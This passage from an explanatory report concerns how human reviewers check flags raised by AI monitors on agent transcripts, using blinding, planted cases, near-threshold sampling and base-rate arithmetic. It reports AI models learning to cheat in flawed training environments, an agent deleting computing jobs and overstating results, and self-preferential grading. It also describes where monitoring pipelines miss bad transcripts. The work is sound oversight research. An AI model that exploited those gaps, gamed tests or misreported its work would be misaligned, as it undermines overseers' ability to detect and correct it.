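| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Verdict only | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Lower |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | Lower |
| Two opposing arguments | No clear change | No clear change |

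Selected quotations were the only help that clearly improved overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. (The figures in the table imply a lower starting point of about 67%.) Verdicts with reasoning helped most when the AI was right but misled raters when it was wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Raw search results neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because raters ignored them. The AI seems to have helped by picking out the few sentences worth reading, and raters could benefit from that without knowing what it had concluded.

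The benefit had disappeared when Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of raters. Raters working without help had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. Quotations no longer made a clear difference on the uncertain sentences, and the full output with verdicts and confidence now made raters less accurate. People who review transcripts every week are probably more like these practised raters than the beginners. A developer should therefore repeat its tests as reviewers gain experience, because a display that helps at first may stop helping.

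The raters could read a quotation from a web page without learning whether the AI thought the sentence was true, whereas a reviewer sent to step 412 of an agent's transcript will guess that the monitor found something wrong there. Pointing to a passage hides the monitor's reasons and the exact accusation, but it reveals the flag unless the software also marks passages in control cases. The software could mark the highest-scoring passage in every transcript, including harmless ones.

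A pointer from an AI helps a reviewer only if it directs them to the right place. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked 106 UK freelancers to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 difficult questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants first estimated which of two answers was correct, then saw the model's answer and revised their estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. Half of them also received six research questions that the model had written to help them check its answer.

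The research questions did not help. Participants who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who did not and 75% for the model alone. For the answers the model got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its research questions would help a non-expert find the truth. A separate monitor might be better at suggesting where reviewers should look, but the result is a reason to test such suggestions before relying on them.

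Participants also became more confident in the model's answer after doing their own research, even when it was wrong. They often explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, and suggest that a judge in an ideal oversight experiment would not know which answer the model favours. Their experiment did not test how much this would help, because everyone saw the model's answer before starting the research. Participants still ended up less confident in wrong answers than in right ones, so their research had some value. The topics were also hard for non-experts, so a programmer reviewing code might do better.

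For transcripts, a developer could combine a neutral pointer with delayed reveal. The reviewer would see the user's request, the marked passage and several steps on either side, with the rest of the transcript available. The reviewer would record what the agent did and whether the request allowed it before seeing the monitor's verdict and reasons. The main risk is that the reviewer never looks beyond the marked passage. The developer can measure this by including some known bad transcripts with the mark in the wrong place.

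### A hundred bad transcripts in a million

Serious misbehaviour is much rarer than benefit fraud, which changes what control cases can do. Suppose a developer has a million transcripts, 100 of which are bad, and its monitor flags 1,000, including 80 of the bad ones.

| | Bad | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 998,980 | 999,000 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

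The monitor catches 80% of the bad transcripts, but only 8% of its flags are correct. Even so, a flag raises the chance that a transcript is bad from 0.01% to 8%, an 800-fold increase. In the benefits example, a flag raised the chance of fraud only 23-fold.

Adding 1,000 random unflagged transcripts to the queue would help hide the flag, but the developer would learn almost nothing about what the monitor misses. These controls would contain on average 1,000 × 20 / 999,000, or 0.02, bad transcripts, so there is a 98% chance that they would contain none. By the rule of three, finding none is compatible with as many as 3,000 missed cases among the 999,000. The developer therefore could not tell whether the monitor was catching 80% of bad transcripts or under 3%.

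Measuring misses this way would require a much larger sample. To have a 95% chance of finding even one of the 20 misses, reviewers would have to read about 139,000 unflagged transcripts, which would take more than 50 years at 50 a week. Even the 1,000 controls would increase the review time from 20 weeks to 40, so a developer that wants to hide the flag may have to review fewer flagged transcripts to make room for them.

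Some real searches involve even rarer events. Anthropic scanned 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, then found a fourth in a set that the scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. A first stage selected 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs, and no others as serious. At 50 transcripts a week, human reviewers would have needed about 3,500 years to read the 9.2 million. The fourth incident also shows a limit of random controls. A sample of the transcripts that a monitor has scanned cannot reveal a problem in transcripts it never received.

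Reading randomly chosen transcripts is still useful for finding common problems. Anthropic reports that its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and automated tests, and chose a substantial minority of them by random sampling, text searches or other methods that did not depend on a model's score. They found few important problems that the scoring models had missed. This is good evidence that the models were not overlooking a problem that occurred in one transcript in 20, but little evidence about one that occurs in one in 50,000.

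### Planting known cases

A developer can measure misses more cheaply by planting transcripts that it already knows to be bad. They might come from past incidents, from models deliberately trained to misbehave, or from real transcripts that staff have edited. The developer feeds them into the pipeline with ordinary traffic and counts how many make it through each stage:

share that people act on = share the monitor flags × share of those that reach a reviewer × share of those that the reviewer escalates

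Suppose the monitor flags 80% of bad transcripts, the later filters pass on 80% of those, and reviewers escalate 90% of those they see. Reviewers will then escalate about 58% of all bad transcripts (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9). A developer that published only the monitor's 80% flag rate would make its oversight look much more effective than it is.

Anthropic tested the middle step by adding five transcripts from an internal exercise to a day's traffic. The later filters and summaries surfaced four of them. With only five cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share surfaced runs from 28% to 99%. The test also did not measure whether a person would have recognised the four as dangerous. GovAI recommends that companies publish both the share of planted attacks that reach human reviewers and the share of those that reviewers escalate. Blinding could change only the second figure.

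A developer would need to get about 60 planted transcripts to reviewers to estimate their catch rate to within about 10 percentage points. This would take 12 weeks if it placed five a week directly in the reviewers' queue. If it instead added the transcripts at the start of the pipeline in the example above, it would need about 94, because only 64% would reach a reviewer.

The same method can test whether blinding works. The developer would show the monitor's verdict to a random half of the reviewers and only the marked passage to the rest, then compare how many of the planted cases each group caught. The developer should also plant harmless transcripts with false flags, as Duolingo did with its proctors, to detect reviewers who escalate everything.

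But planting cases changes the queue. If 4 of the 50 transcripts that reviewers read each week are bad, adding five planted ones raises the share from 8% to 16%. Reviewers may become more alert, so the measured catch rate could be higher than it would be without planted cases. The added alertness may itself be useful. Anthropic observed that employees who approve Claude Code's commands are not very cautious, probably because almost none of the commands they check are malicious. Regularly planting cases would give reviewers a reason to keep looking, as fake weapons do for airport screeners.

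Planted cases test only for the kinds of failure that someone has thought of. If the planted cases are more obvious than real misbehaviour, the results will be too optimistic. GovAI raises a similar problem with OpenAI's evidence for its monitor. OpenAI found that the monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged, but this is not very informative if employees notice only obvious cases.

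### Sampling just below the threshold

Planted cases can't reveal an unfamiliar kind of failure, so a developer also needs to look for real ones that the monitor missed. It can do this far more efficiently by reading transcripts that the monitor almost flagged. Suppose that 12 of the 20 missed transcripts are among the 4,000 that scored just below the threshold. A random 1,000 of those 4,000 would contain three missed transcripts on average, 150 times as many as a random 1,000 of all unflagged transcripts. The chance of finding at least one would be 97%.

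Finding three missed cases in this one-in-four sample would suggest about 12 in the whole band. The other eight missed cases are spread among 995,000 low-scoring transcripts, and this method will not find them. The method can show that the threshold is too high, but not that the monitor misses a whole type of behaviour.

These near misses also make better controls than random transcripts, because they probably contain something odd and are harder to distinguish from flagged ones. A developer with limited reading time could take most of its controls from just below the threshold and a few from everywhere else.

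In a pipeline with several stages, the cases that later filters discard are another set of near misses. Anthropic describes two incidents in which Claude Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged both, but neither reached a researcher, probably because the later stages focused on more dangerous kinds of behaviour. A reviewer who regularly read a random sample of discarded flags would have had some chance of finding them.

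Human reviewers dismiss correct flags too. Models practise tasks in training environments, and a flawed environment can teach them to cheat. Anthropic used automated monitors to find such flaws, but in some cases human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms and the flawed environments stayed in use. By spring 2026, problems were appearing faster than the company could filter or fix them. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

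Hiding the flags would probably not have solved this, because the reviewers already gave them too little weight. The developer could instead mix a sample of dismissed cases with others and send them to a second reviewer who doesn't know that a monitor flagged them or that a colleague dismissed them. If the second reviewer often found a real problem, the overseer would know that the first reviewers were too quick to dismiss flags.

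### Hiding that an AI did the work

A developer must also decide whether to tell reviewers that an AI produced the work they are reviewing. Hiding this makes most sense when the purpose is to grade the work or compare models. Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model writes better bug reports than its old model or its engineers do. Graders who know who wrote each report may favour the one they expect to be better, just as conference reviewers favoured papers from famous authors. Recchia and colleagues warn that people's beliefs about a model can bias them before they check anything, even if they only guess what the model would have answered.

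The company should remove the names, put the reports in a common format and shuffle them. Models often have a recognisable style, so it should also ask graders to guess which model wrote each report. To test whether names affect graders' preferences, it could reveal them for a random half of the comparisons. If graders preferred the new model 50% of the time without names and 55% with them, the company would need about 1,560 comparisons in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

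Model graders can have a similar bias. When Anthropic told its models that they were grading their own outputs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a modest preference for its own work where quality was a matter of judgment. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 showed effectively none.

Hiding AI authorship makes less sense when the purpose is to catch harm. Anthropic says its staff know the typical mistakes of Claude Mythos Preview, such as writing vulnerable code and overstating research results, and so have a reason to check its work. A reviewer who thought an experienced colleague had written the code might not look for these faults. Authorship also affects whether an action was acceptable. An engineer may have permission to delete a shared database, while an agent asked to tidy a folder does not. In any case, a long record of commands and automated replies is almost impossible to pass off as a person's work.

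Reviewers who know a model's usual faults can focus too narrowly on them, so a developer may want to tell reviewers that an AI produced a transcript but not which model. Reviewers could receive a list of faults common to all the developer's agents, and the software would reveal the model after they recorded a finding on each transcript. The developer could then compare how often old and new models misbehave without the new model's reputation affecting the count, and the overseer would still learn which model to fix.
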